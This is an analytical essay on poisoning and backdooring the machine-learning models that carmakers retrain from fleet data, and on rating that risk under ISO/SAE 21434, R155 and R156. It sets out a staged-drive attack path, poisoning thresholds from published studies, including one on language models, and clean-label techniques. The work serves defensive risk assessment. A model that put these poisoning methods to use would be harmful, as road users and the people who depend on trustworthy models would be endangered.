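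Parsons and Li (2026) argue in *Mirage* that an attacker has no natural way to change the labels when a company collects and annotates its data in house. That is reasonable if people do the labelling. But a carmaker that derives labels from how customers drive, as in the invented example, is exposed to attacks that change labels, which are the simpler and generally stronger type.

### Attacks that leave the labels correct

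In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only on objects that really belong to the class the attacker wants, and the network learns to treat it as a feature of that class. When the trigger later appears on a different object, it can outweigh that object's real features. According to *HalluProbe* (2026), such attacks are generally weaker than those with wrong labels but harder to notice.

*Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack on image classifiers that needs control of at most 0.05% of the training data. The attacker needs to know only the training images of the target class, and the trigger also works as a physical object in front of a camera.

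Han and colleagues found another way to make the labels look right. Networks take in small images, so the training program shrinks each recorded image. The researchers altered pixels so that shrinking turned a full-size picture of a right-hand bend into a left-hand bend with the two cones in it. A labeller who looked at the full-size picture would approve the label. Using 100 images from each direction, they turned the predicted path by 21 to 35 degrees. A maker could expose the attack by showing its labellers the reduced image. The attacker must also change the file, which is possible with a compromised car or server access but not by only staging a scene on the road.

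Parsons and Li attacked a detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. They trained the finished detector further on 3,260 frames from the public KITTI dataset, after adding a dense cluster of points to a car in 16 of them (0.5%). When they then added the same cluster to a cyclist, the detector reported a car instead in 83% of cases. The figure for pedestrians was 63%, and the average was 73%. A cluster of the same size with randomly arranged points succeeded in 42% of cases.

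This result calls for caution. Both figures come from poisoned models, so they do not show how often the cluster would fool a clean one. That matters because the researchers had shaped the cluster to look like a car to a similar detector. The detector's score on clean data also fell from 63.6 to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute the fall to the extra training rather than the poison, because the score fell slightly more with the random cluster. Whatever the cause, a maker that compares the new model with the old one would probably not release it. On a second detector, with 10% of frames poisoned, their cluster reached only 47.5%, compared with 56.5% for the random cluster, although theirs did better than the random one when they counted only confident detections. They did all of this by adding points to recorded data, without building an object.

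### Models that predict the scene and plan the path

*DETOUR* (2026) notes that detectors have received less attention than classifiers because they must locate an object as well as name it. Researchers have also studied attacks on later stages between the camera and the steering. *BadDepth* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the car ahead disappear from a model's distance estimates. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the way several nearby cars move, so there is no physical object, such as a sticker or cone, to find.

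*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a world model, a network that predicts how the scene in front of the car will continue. A second network plans the car's path from that prediction. The researchers used eight-frame clips from the public nuScenes dataset. In some clips, they added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames and left the last four as recorded, with no rider, so the model learned to predict that such riders would disappear.

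With 2.5% of the training clips poisoned, the rider vanished from the prediction and the planned path continued unsafely in 70% of the test cases. The rate was 86% with 5% poisoned and 12.5% with clean training. The planner's error on ordinary clips did not increase. The tests used only recorded clips, so no vehicle responded to the plans.

A model of this kind needs no labeller, because the later frames of a recording serve as the correct answer for the earlier ones. Human checks on labels would therefore not stop the attack, although the attacker needs access to the files to edit the rider in. The backdoor also responded to objects its designers did not intend as triggers. A rider in blue caused the same failure in 25% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31%, at least twice the rate at which the clean model failed with the yellow rider. A tester might therefore notice something odd without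 knowing the exact trigger.

The smallest numbers come from robotics. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a robot arm to put a Lego brick on a square, using 320 clean recordings and three poisoned ones. The trigger was a word in the typed instruction. The arm never completed the task when the word was present, and otherwise succeeded about half the time, as it had before the poisoning. Even one poisoned recording reduced success with the word to 6.7%, but the word also lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate, to 27.8%. Each poisoned recording also contains many poisoned examples, since it lasts 15 seconds and pairs every moment with the same false movement.

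### Federated learning

In federated learning, each car keeps its recordings and trains its own copy of the model. The cars send the changes in the weights to the maker, which combines them into a new version. This protects customers' privacy, but the maker can no longer look at the recordings.

Two experiments apply the method to German and Belgian traffic signs. In *FL-PBM* (2026), 40 of 100 simulated participants train in each round on the German signs, and 30% of those are malicious. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) uses 40 of 300, with up to 30% malicious. In a fleet of 500,000 cars, 30% would be 150,000, more than any plausible attacker could control through staged drives. An attacker could more realistically reach that number through a software flaw that lets them take over many cars at once. Both papers test defences, however,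 so 30% is a deliberately severe test rather than the minimum an attacker needs.

*Poster: FedWM-Guard* (2026) assumes that authenticated cars may still behave maliciously. Several such cars can split one harmful change into parts that each look harmless, so checking each car's identity would not help.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Suppose the maker in the example collects ten times as many images next year. The attackers would need ten times as many staged drives if the backdoor's formation depends on the share of images that are poisoned, but no more than before if it depends on the number.

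For language models, the success of a poisoning attack seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) tested models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with the larger ones trained on proportionally more clean text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt a model of any size tested, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

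The closest parallel in vision is research on models that learn to match images with captions. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) held the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the size of the dataset, up to three million pairs. The attack's success rate barely changed, except with 75 poisoned pairs in a set of more than a million. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), 75 poisoned pairs, or 0.0025% of the data, still produced a success rate of 95%. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) instead held the poisoned share fixed as the dataset grew. The success rate rose quickly until there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, so it did not depend on the share alone. The noisier of the two datasets needed more poisoned samples before its success rate levelled off.

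The way training works may explain this. Training adjusts the network's weights after each small batch of images. One pass through the data includes all 400 poisoned images, however many clean ones there are, and a larger dataset only spaces them further apart. Whether the network retains the exception then depends only on the number of poisoned images, unless training on the clean images in between gradually erases it, in which case the share of poisoned images matters too. Clean images without the mark don't directly train the network to drop the exception, but they do change the same weights.

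Other experiments suggest that the share of poisoned data matters. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three triggers failed completely when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned for LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that had worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%. In *CIS-BA* (2025), which attacks a camera-based object detector using a person holding an umbrella as the trigger, success rose with the share and levelled off above 0.9%. However, these experiments, like the lane and lidar ones, cannot separate the effect of the share from that of the number of poisoned samples, because the two rise together within a single dataset.

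*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) separates them. It kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 while the dataset and the number of classes grew, and the success rate of a standard attack fell from 99.98% to 0.03%. This is weaker evidence against a constant number than it looks, because the attack targets every class at once, so the same 12,000 images had to cover more classes. The attackers in the example want to change only one speed limit into another.

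The claim that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough is therefore fairly well supported for image-and-caption models but undecided for the detectors and sign readers in cars. The result is harder to transfer to cars because the language and caption models learned from the poisoned data during their main training, whereas fleet retraining usually starts from the previous version's weights. In that respect, fleet retraining is more like the LLaVA experiments, which adjusted an existing model. However, Parsons and Li also started from a finished detector, and 16 frames still had a large effect.

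### The example's 0.02% and the published figures

The table sets the 400 images of the example beside the experiments. The last column divides each experiment's poisoned share by 0.02%.

| Study | Task | Poisoned samples | Result with the trigger | Share relative to the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Speed-limit signs | 400 of 2,000,000 (0.02%) | 30 read as 80 (assumed) | 1 |
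| *CleanCLIP* | Matching images and captions | 75 of about 3,000,000 (0.0025%) | 95% success | 1/8 |
| Parsons and Li | Lidar detection | 16 of 3,260 (0.5%) | 73% success | 25 |
| Han and colleagues | Lane detection | 20 of 3,626 (0.55%) | Path off by 16 to 25 degrees | 28 |
| Bühler and Schutera | Robot arm | 3 added to 320 (0.9%) | Task never completed | 46 |
| Shuai and colleagues | Scene prediction and planning | 2.5% of clips | 70% success | 125 |
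| Liao and colleagues | Lane detection | 10% of images | 66.5% to 95.4% success | 500 |

The 400 manipulated images in the example far exceed the 20 or fewer samples that made lane and lidar models fail. However, their share of the training data is at least 25 times smaller than in any driving experiment in the table. *Narcissus* reports an attack with a closer share, 0.05% or less, but on general image classifiers rather than driving models.

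An assessor can express this uncertainty as a range of attacker effort. If the attackers need 0.5% of the data, as in the lidar experiment, they must supply 10,000 images. At a limit of four images per car, that takes 2,500 cars instead of 100, which would be a large and conspicuous operation. However, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single sample can be enough for some simple models, although the proof does not cover whether anyone would notice that sample.

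The example is therefore possible but optimistic for the attackers. A maker could replace much of the guesswork by poisoning copies of its training set with 40, 400 and 4,000 images and retraining the model on each copy.

### Retraining on clean data

The maker in the example retrains every quarter, but evidence is mixed on whether retraining removes a backdoor once the attackers stop. Gu and colleagues retrained their sign network for another task, and the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. Liao and colleagues trained a poisoned lane model on clean images for 50 more passes, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. In *CleanCLIP*, by contrast, further training on 50,000 correctly labelled images removed the backdoor, regardless of how many poisoned pairs had created it.

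The lane experiment most closely resembles fleet retraining because the task stayed the same. In *CleanCLIP*, the model had to learn a new task, sorting images into classes, which may have changed more of what it had already learned. Each experiment retrained the model only once, so the results do not show what would remain after a year of quarterly updates.

The maker's archive may matter more than the number of updates. If the 400 images stay in the training set, the next version learns from them again, even if the maker trains it from scratch. To remove the images, the maker must know which ones they are.

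Using the trigger often, however, may weaken the backdoor. Once the corrupted model is in the cars, it reads a marked 30 sign as 80 while most drivers slow to 30. The upload rule selects such disagreements, and the labelling rule gives them the correct label. The next training set would then contain marked signs labelled 30, which contradict the exception the model learned. Attackers who use the mark only once avoid this correction.

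### Cases in production fleets

None of the works discussed here reports a confirmed case of a poisoned model in a production fleet. Researchers carried out all the attacks themselves, on public datasets or test vehicles. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a page by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), gives the example of a poisoned sign-recognition model with a yellow sticky note as the trigger, and warns that the poisoning would be difficult to detect in tests. The page presents this as a possible attack and names no incident.

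A lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a misread speed limit caused by the trigger looks like the ordinary errors that every sign reader makes. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to notice the mark and then find the same mark in the training data, which only the maker holds. An assessor still can't estimate how often the attack happens and has to rely on laboratory results.

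### Clip selection, deduplication and human labelling

In most of these experiments, researchers added poisoned samples directly to a finished dataset and trained on every sample. A carmaker's pipeline first selects recordings, may remove duplicates and then labels what remains. Laboratory results do not show how many poisoned images would remain after these steps, or whether some of the steps would help the attackers.

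Clip selection could help the attackers considerably. In the earlier case of 20 marked signs, passes by other customers would provide 1,200 correct examples against the attackers' 400 false ones, provided that the mark was still in place. If all of these examples reached the training set, three-quarters of them would carry the label 30, and the network would be unlikely to learn the exception. But a rule that uploads only clips in which the old model and the driver disagree would keep the attackers' passes and discard the ordinary ones, in which the model reads 30 and the driver does 30.

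Deduplication, by contrast, reduces the share of manipulated images. Twenty recordings of the same sign look much alike, apart from the light and the weather. If the maker keeps one picture per sign, only 20 of the 400 manipulated images remain, or one in 100,000 if the rest of the dataset stays the same size. Twenty images were enough for Han and colleagues in a set of 3,626, but their result does not show that 20 would be enough among two million. The attackers could respond by marking more signs, but this would take more work and make them more likely to be seen.

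Human labelling would defeat the staged drives if a person looked at every image. With two million images, the maker is more likely to check a sample. If reviewers look at 1%, or 20,000 images, they will see about four of the poisoned ones, and the chance that they see at least one is 98%. But if the labelling rule also mislabels 2% of images without any attack, the same sample contains about 400 other wrong labels. A reviewer who corrects the four poisoned images along with the rest, without investigating further, leaves about 396 poisoned images in the training set. Automated review may not do better. When Liao and colleagues asked a model that interprets images and text to look for anomalies, it flagged 6% of the pictures with cones and 3% of those with mud. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images are labelled correctly, so reviewers would find no wrong labels to correct.

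## Placing the attack in a lifecycle phase and rating its risk under ISO/SAE 21434

An assessor who accepts that a few hundred staged images might corrupt the sign reader must then enter the attack in the maker's risk assessment, with a lifecycle phase and a risk value. The phase largely determines who in the company handles the attack, and the risk value determines how much they must do about it. R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 divide a vehicle's life into different phases, and fleet retraining fits neither set well.

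### Under R155, development ends at type approval

In UNECE's consolidated text of R155, the development phase is the period before the authority approves the vehicle type (paragraph 2.5). The production phase lasts as long as the maker builds the type (2.6), and the post-production phase runs from then until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road (2.7). A model retrained for cars that customers already drive comes after approval, so it never falls in the development phase, however much development work it takes. Its phase depends on whether the factory still builds the car. If it does, the model belongs to the production phase, and otherwise to the post-production phase. If the maker also installs the same weights in a new type awaiting approval, the same file is in the development phase for one car and the production phase for another.

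The phase matters for duties that end with approval. Paragraph 7.3.6, for instance, requires security testing "prior to type approval", and its wording does not require the maker to repeat the tests for every retrained model. The duty to assess risks continues after approval. The CSMS must include processes for keeping the risk assessment current in all three phases (7.2.2.2(f)), and paragraph 5.1.1(b) accepts an assessment that the maker carried out "during development phase or retrospectively". A maker therefore can't justify an outdated assessment on the grounds that development has ended.

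On a strict reading, paragraph 8.1 of R155 discourages manufacturers from updating their risk assessments. A manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification of the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance or the documentation that R155 requires, which includes the outcome of the risk assessment. If it reassesses its sign reader every quarter, it has to report any new result, whereas it has nothing to report if it leaves the old result on file. Leaving the old result there breaches the duty to keep the assessment current, but the authority would have to discover the breach without a notification.

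### ISO/SAE 21434 returns each update to development

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), divides development into concept (clause 9), product development (clause 10) and validation (clause 11). Production (clause 12), operations and maintenance (clause 13) and the end of support (clause 14) follow. Clause 13 covers incident response and updates, but the update itself is engineered under the development clauses. A retrained model therefore goes through development again every quarter, although the development phase under R155 ended long before.

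The table follows the invented example through these clauses. Fleet cars gather the data during operation, the maker creates the fault during a new development activity, and the harm occurs during operation.

| Step in the example | Clauses of ISO/SAE 21434 | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers speed past marked signs and the cars upload the clips | 13, with the continual activities of 8 | The team that runs fleet data collection |
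| The maker labels the clips and trains the model | 9 to 11 | The perception developers or their supplier |
| The maker signs the model and sends it out | 13 | The update team |
| A car reads a marked 30 sign as 80 | 8 and 13 | The team that monitors cars in the field |

Returning to the development clauses means reopening their work products, the documents that each activity must produce. For a new sign reader, these include the TARA, the cybersecurity goals and requirements, the test results, and the cybersecurity case, a structured argument that the remaining risks are not unreasonable. A routine retraining leaves the goals and requirements mostly unchanged, but it undermines the test results and the cybersecurity case because both are based on weights that the car no longer uses. It may also change the TARA if the maker has altered its upload or labelling rules. The standard lets a company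 tailor its activities, so the maker can decide in advance which documents to reopen for each quarterly retraining and justify that choice once.

The standard gives little help with revising the TARA. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, found that it applies the TARA in the concept phase and mentions only in a side note that threat scenarios can change when a company evaluates a security event. It does not explain when to revise the rest of the TARA or what information the revision needs. The researchers, who drew on their own industry projects and on discussions with practitioners at seven or more automotive companies, propose a continual process in which developing any software update prompts a revision of the TARA. Grimm (2026), in *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*, likewise argues that makers must keep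 updating risk assessments while the cars are in use.

Doing this by hand every quarter is a lot of work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, built DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to construct and rate the attack paths. Companies including the carmaker Xiaomi have used it to generate more than 8,200 attack trees (diagrams of the ways to reach an attacker's goal). The system works from a description of components and the channels between them, so it could find an attack that poisons fleet data only if the description included the labelling tool and the training cluster.

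### Is it an attack on development or on operation?

The staged drives are arguably a development-time attack, because the fault arises when the maker trains the model. The attackers exploit a labelling rule that trusts drivers, and this rule is a development tool. One objective of clause 5 is to provide evidence that a company's tools do not adversely affect cybersecurity. The data and model checks that could stop the attack also take place before release. On this view, the perception developers own the risk.

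One reason to call this an operational attack is that the attackers act on public roads, in customers' cars, perhaps years after approval. They can try again every quarter, so a single assessment at the start of the project would miss them. The team that runs the fleet also holds the records that could expose them, such as which cars supplied the clips of a particular sign. The choice of phase also affects incident response. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a cybersecurity incident as a "situation in the field", and Grimm and colleagues point out that this excludes incidents during development if "in the field" means in operation. On that reading, if a labeller discovered the 400 false labels before training, the discovery would not count as an incident and no response would be required.

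The development view is better for deciding who owns the risk, because only the developers can refuse to train on a clip or hold back a model. The maker can easily fix the weakness in the definition of an incident by stating in its own procedures that suspicious training data count as an incident, whichever team finds them.

This division is harder when a supplier is involved. Clause 7 requires customer and supplier to assign their cybersecurity responsibilities, but Grimm and colleagues found it unclear in practice which of them should perform the TARA, and knew of no common format for exchanging the results. Companies also share as little of the results as they can, because the results are sensitive. Suppose the supplier of the camera system trains the sign reader and the carmaker labels the clips. Neither can rate the attack alone, because the supplier can estimate how many false labels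 the network tolerates, while the carmaker knows how easily a driver can produce one.

### Assets, damage and attack path

In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) list the TARA steps as identifying assets and threat scenarios, rating the impact, analysing attack paths, rating their feasibility, determining a risk value and deciding on treatment.

An asset is an object that has value and properties worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the example, the possible assets are the recordings, the labels and the weights. The weights are used in the car and are clearly within the standard's scope. The recordings and labels are on servers, which a company can consider but which are, in the standard's words, "not in the scope of this document". Under R155, the maker must consider interactions with external systems, so it cannot ignore the servers.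 A TARA that leaves out the servers may therefore conform to the standard without meeting the regulation's requirements.

The engineer has to define the integrity of the labels carefully. The staged drives violate it 400 times if it means that each label gives the limit on the sign, but not if it means only that nobody altered the labels after the labelling rule produced them. The standard allows the first, broader definition. It defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", without requiring unauthorised access, and it counts a flaw in an operational process as a weakness. The staged scene fits these definitions more easily than it fits R155's "cyber threats".

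A damage scenario is an adverse consequence for a road user. Here, the assistance function takes the speed limit outside a school to be 80, and the car accelerates and hits a child. A threat scenario is the potential cause of the damage scenario. Breier and Hou advise naming the property that the attacker violates in the threat scenario and describing the technique in the attack path. The entry would then be "loss of integrity of the sign reader's weights, so that the car overstates the speed limit". With this wording, staged scenes, forged uploads and altered labels all become paths to one threat scenario, so the assessor can compare them.

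The path for the staged scene has five steps:

1. The attackers learn or guess that the maker derives labels from drivers' speed.
2. They choose a mark and put it on 20 signs that show 30.
3. They drive past each sign 20 times at 80 km/h.
4. The maker uploads and labels the clips, trains the model, signs it and sends it to the fleet.
5. The attackers put the mark on a sign outside a school.

### Rating the impact and the feasibility

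The assessor rates the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Safety is the deciding category here, and severe is the natural rating because a pedestrian is unlikely to survive a collision at 80 km/h. The rating should not drop to major on the assumption that the supervising driver will brake, since drivers supervise a reliable system less closely.

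Feasibility is much harder to rate. Annex G of the standard offers an attack-potential method as one example. The assessor gives points for five factors and adds them up. A higher total means a more difficult attack. The table scores two attackers, using the points that Breier and Hou reproduce. One is proficient, works from public knowledge and needs a month. The other is an expert who needs half a year and confidential details of the network and the labelling rule. Both drive their own cars on public roads, so they have an unlimited window of opportunity, and both need only standard equipment.

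| Factor | Points in Annex G | Proficient attacker | Expert attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 17 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
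| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 7, high | 30, very low |
| Risk value with severe impact | From 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) | 5 | 2 |

The rating can fall anywhere on the scale. In the standard's example matrix, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 5 if its feasibility is high, 4 if medium, 3 if low and 2 if very low. According to Breier and Hou, companies commonly act on risks of 3 or higher. By that threshold, a maker that assumed the proficient attacker would have to treat the risk, while one that assumed the expert could leave it alone, even though the marked signs are the same.

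Elapsed time accounts for 13 points of the 23-point difference between the attackers' totals, knowledge for 7 and expertise for 3. If the expert needed only a month, the expert's total would fall to 17, a medium feasibility rating. If the expert needed half a year but no confidential knowledge, it would be 23, a low rating. The result also depends on the table used. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points instead of 17 for an elapsed time of up to six months. On that scale the expert's total is 23 and the risk value rises from 2 to 3, which crosses the common threshold for action.

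Annex G also contains a simpler method that rates feasibility by attack vector alone, with a network attack rated high and a physical attack very low. The staged scene is physical, since it consists of paint and driving, but the false evidence reaches the maker over a network, so an assessor could defend either rating. The same ambiguity affects the rigour of the maker's later cybersecurity activities, because assurance levels scale that rigour and the standard's example for setting them also uses the attack vector. Breier and Hou recommend the attack-potential method for important paths that involve physical access, and it is the better choice here too, despite its wide range.

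### Where the points fit poisoning badly

Elapsed time covers finding a weakness and developing and applying the attack. It is unclear whether it also covers waiting for the maker to retrain the model. In the example, the attackers may finish their drives in a month and then wait most of a quarter for the next retraining. If the wait counts, the proficient attacker gets 17 points for time instead of 4, and the total rises from 7 to 20. The feasibility rating then drops from high to low because the maker retrains slowly. This makes little sense if the rating is meant to measure effort, since waiting takes the attackers almost no effort.

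A similar problem arises when an assessor combines several steps. DefenseWeaver scores each factor by the hardest step, whereas Breier and Hou rate the complete path. If choosing the mark, testing it and staging the drives take three weeks each, elapsed time scores 4 under DefenseWeaver's method because no step takes more than a month, but 17 when the assessor counts all nine weeks. The feasibility is again high under the first method and low under the second.

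The most important unknown in a poisoning attack is the number of manipulated images it takes, and none of the five factors measures that directly. On the earlier estimates, the attackers could need anywhere from 100 to 2,500 cars, but cars count as standard equipment regardless of their number. An assessor could rate the window of opportunity as difficult, which adds 10 points and raises the proficient attacker's total to 17, a medium feasibility rating. Difficult is the highest rating for that factor, so an operation with 2,500 cars would score the same as one with 100 if the assessor considered both difficult.

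The factors also don't measure how many cars an attack affects. Poisoning one model affects 500,000 cars, but it might score about as many points as an attack on a single car. In their method for hardware attacks, Breier and Hou address this separately by asking whether a result carries over to other units. If it does and the impact is major or severe, they require test results that the assessor can review before any resistance can count in the rating.

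After release, the attack becomes far easier for anybody who learns what the mark looks like. They need no expertise, only some paint and at most a day, so the total is 0 if the mark is public. Breier and Hou describe a similar change for hardware, where the first attacker may need months but a later one needs only the published procedure. They note that smart-card certification rates the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not do. For a poisoned model, the maker should at least record two ratings, one for planting the backdoor and one for using it.

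### Evidence that would narrow the rating

Because elapsed time and knowledge account for 20 of the 23 points, the maker should investigate them before arguing about expertise. To assess knowledge, it can list what the attackers must know at each step and search for it in patents, conference talks and owners' manuals. It can also check what customers could learn by watching when their own cars upload clips. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated published attacks on vehicle cameras under ISO/SAE 21434 in *SoK*. They based the knowledge rating on how much of the system each attack assumes the attacker can see. By that approach, the lane attack of Liao and colleagues would require confidential knowledge, because its attacker knows the training set and the model's design. An attack that relies only on a visible mark and a plausible guess about labelling would require public knowledge.

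The maker can estimate elapsed time by giving a small team only public information and measuring how long the team takes to get false labels into a separate copy of the training set. The poisoning trials suggested earlier would show how many false labels the team has to produce. If 400 mislabeled images fail and 4,000 succeed, the maker has a reason to rate the attack as harder and can record the result next to the points.

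Until the maker has such results, it must choose a provisional rating. Breier and Hou's rule for hardware gives no credit for undemonstrated resistance and treats knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information. In the example, this rule gives the proficient attacker's 7 points and a risk value of 5. They caution that sensor spoofing and supply-chain manipulation need their own interpretation of feasibility, so the rule applies here only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because in both cases a very low feasibility rating implies that the system resists the attack, and somebody should have checked that claim.

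The assessor must also rate the other attack paths. For example, an employee of the labelling firm could change 400 labels. This would take a week (1 point), proficient skill (3), confidential knowledge (7) and a moderate window of opportunity (4), for a total of 15, which is medium feasibility. The standard suggests rating a threat scenario by its most feasible path, so even if the staged drives scored 30 points, the scenario would be rated medium, with a risk value of 4. However, the employee already has the confidential knowledge through the job. Without those 7 points, the total is 8 and the feasibility is high.

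### Treating the risk

The maker can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It could avoid the part of the risk from staged speeding by having people or a larger network read the signs, instead of deriving speed-limit labels from how people drive. The attackers would then need a clean-label attack.

The maker could reduce the risk by keeping the rule but labelling each sign by the majority of all passes, which would confine the attackers to quiet roads. If that changes the window of opportunity rating to "difficult", the proficient attacker's total rises from 7 to 17, but the risk value falls only from 5 to 4. This control would have corrected every false label in the earlier case of 20 busy signs, but it still leaves a risk that most makers would have to treat, so the maker would need a further control or better evidence.

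Sharing the risk with a supplier by contract does not change the perception model's output. If the maker retains the risk, it may have to record why in a cybersecurity claim. For example, it could claim that the attack takes at least 10,000 images and that the maker's limit on uploads per car prevents any plausible group from supplying that many. This claim is more useful than "very low" alone in the TARA because it states an assumption that later monitoring can check.

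### Published criticism of feasibility ratings

Practitioners disagreed about the attack-potential method before anyone applied it to fleet data. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues, writing from a supplier's perspective in 2022, found its results inconsistent and often unrealistic. Analysts interpreted one of its factors, the window of opportunity, in very different ways. In 2025 Kamtam and colleagues criticised the same factor because it does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, and proposed estimating it by simulation.

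The objection goes further for learned components. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the risk of a poisoning attack on a small classifier of German road signs. They recorded 21 steps for the attacker, about 17 minutes of computing on a desktop computer, and the processor and memory use. They found no sound way to combine steps, seconds and megabytes into a single value for effort, so they reported them separately. Their experiment was crude. They poisoned half of the training images, 2,500 times the share in the invented example, and accuracy fell from 94% to 6%, which any maker would notice. But the difficulty of combining the measures doesn't depend on the share of poisoned images, and the points in Annex G avoid it only by fixing in advance how much each factor counts, with 13 points, for example, for the difference between one month and six.

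The most recent criticism concerns detection. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), ud din and Ahmed simulated an attacker who falsifies the position signal of a lane-keeping system on the car's internal network. The attacker first records the network's ordinary traffic to learn which false values will look normal. The simulated car moved 1.25 metres off course, past the edge of its lane, and none of seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples during the attack. An attacker with the confidential design data did no better.

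With the recording, the attacker no longer needed the confidential data, which reduced the points for knowledge from 7 to 0. The recording also made the attack quicker and less demanding, which removed another 6 points. The total fell from 21 to 8, raising the feasibility rating from low to high. This attack did not involve poisoning, but observation could also replace confidential knowledge in an attack on fleet retraining. A maker that relies on keeping its labelling rule secret should therefore check whether an attacker could infer the rule by observing a car.

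ud din and Ahmed also found that the standard's risk value ignores whether anyone would notice the attack. Their stealthy attack received a 5, and so did four cruder ones that at least one monitor flagged in 66% to 100% of samples. They propose a corrected value,

R = 1 + I · F · E,

where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. With severe impact and high feasibility, I · F is 4. The stealthy attack then scores 4.91, and the cruder ones between 1.00 and 2.35.

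The correction suits poisoning better than the attacks it was designed for, because a check that finds the backdoor before release can prevent the harm, whereas an alarm in a moving car does not by itself bring the car back into its lane. Suppose the maker plants backdoors in 100 trial models and its checks find 60 of them. E is then 0.4, and the risk value falls from 5 to 2.6. But the maker can only plant marks it has thought of. If real attackers choose other marks, the true E may be close to 1, so a maker that uses the formula should also keep the uncorrected value.

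Few published ratings cover poisoned training data. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers on the camera pipeline and sorted the attacks into eight classes, including stickers, projected images, lasers and disrupted timing. They have no class for the manipulation of training data.

### The second edition of the standard

A revision is unlikely to settle these questions soon. Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, reported in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that development of a second edition should start in 2026 and take more than three years, so publication would come in 2029 at the earliest. The group collected comments in 2024, decided on the scope in November 2025, and plans no change to the scope or structure. External systems such as back-end servers will remain out of scope, although the new edition should clarify how vehicles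 depend on them and refer to the standards that cover them.

The group also plans more guidance on the TARA, including how a supplier should conduct one. It plans to include at least two worked examples so that companies do not treat a single example as a blueprint. An example with a retrained model would be useful, but Krzeszewski does not mention one.

A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, will arrive sooner. It develops the assurance levels and introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack should have once the maker's controls are in place. In December 2025, HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) described this as a new concept, expected to appear in an informative annex, which would impose no requirements. By October 2026 the document was being prepared for publication, according to Breier and Hou. A maker could use the concept to set "low"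 as the target for poisoned fleet data and hold back its labelling rule until the evidence supports that rating. It would still have to decide whether waiting for the next retraining counts as effort.

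## Assessing a retrained model under R156

A maker has to decide every quarter whether it may send the new weights to cars that an authority approved with older ones, whatever risk value it assigns to poisoned fleet data. R156 leaves most of this decision to the maker, whose SUMS must include processes for assessing each update. The requirements for these processes are in paragraph 7.1 of the 2021 text of R156, which Glama reproduces. The Vehicle Certification Agency says it examines a SUMS through an audit, in which the maker submits its management system and the agency interviews the people involved.

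### Weights, code and training data

The SUMS requirements apply in full to a package that changes only a model's weights. R156's definition of software includes digital data (paragraph 2.8), and weights are digital data. The definition also mentions instruction, and the instructions for using the weights are already in the car. An update doesn't have to contain new instructions, because a software update includes a change of configuration parameters (2.3), which are also data without instructions. Engineers also call weights the parameters of a network.

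R156's identification and documentation requirements do not apply to the training data in the same way. The images and labels stay on the maker's servers and never become part of the car's control system, so they are not software as R156 defines it. In the invented example, R156 requires the maker to identify and document the one file of weights, but not to document the 2,000,000 images used to produce it or the 400 that corrupted it.

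### Versions, interdependencies and target vehicles

Under paragraph 7.1.1.2, the maker must be able to identify every initial and updated software version of an approved system, together with the relevant hardware and "integrity validation data". That data is usually a hash, a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file is altered. Because the maker computes the hash after training, a model corrupted during training still has a valid hash.

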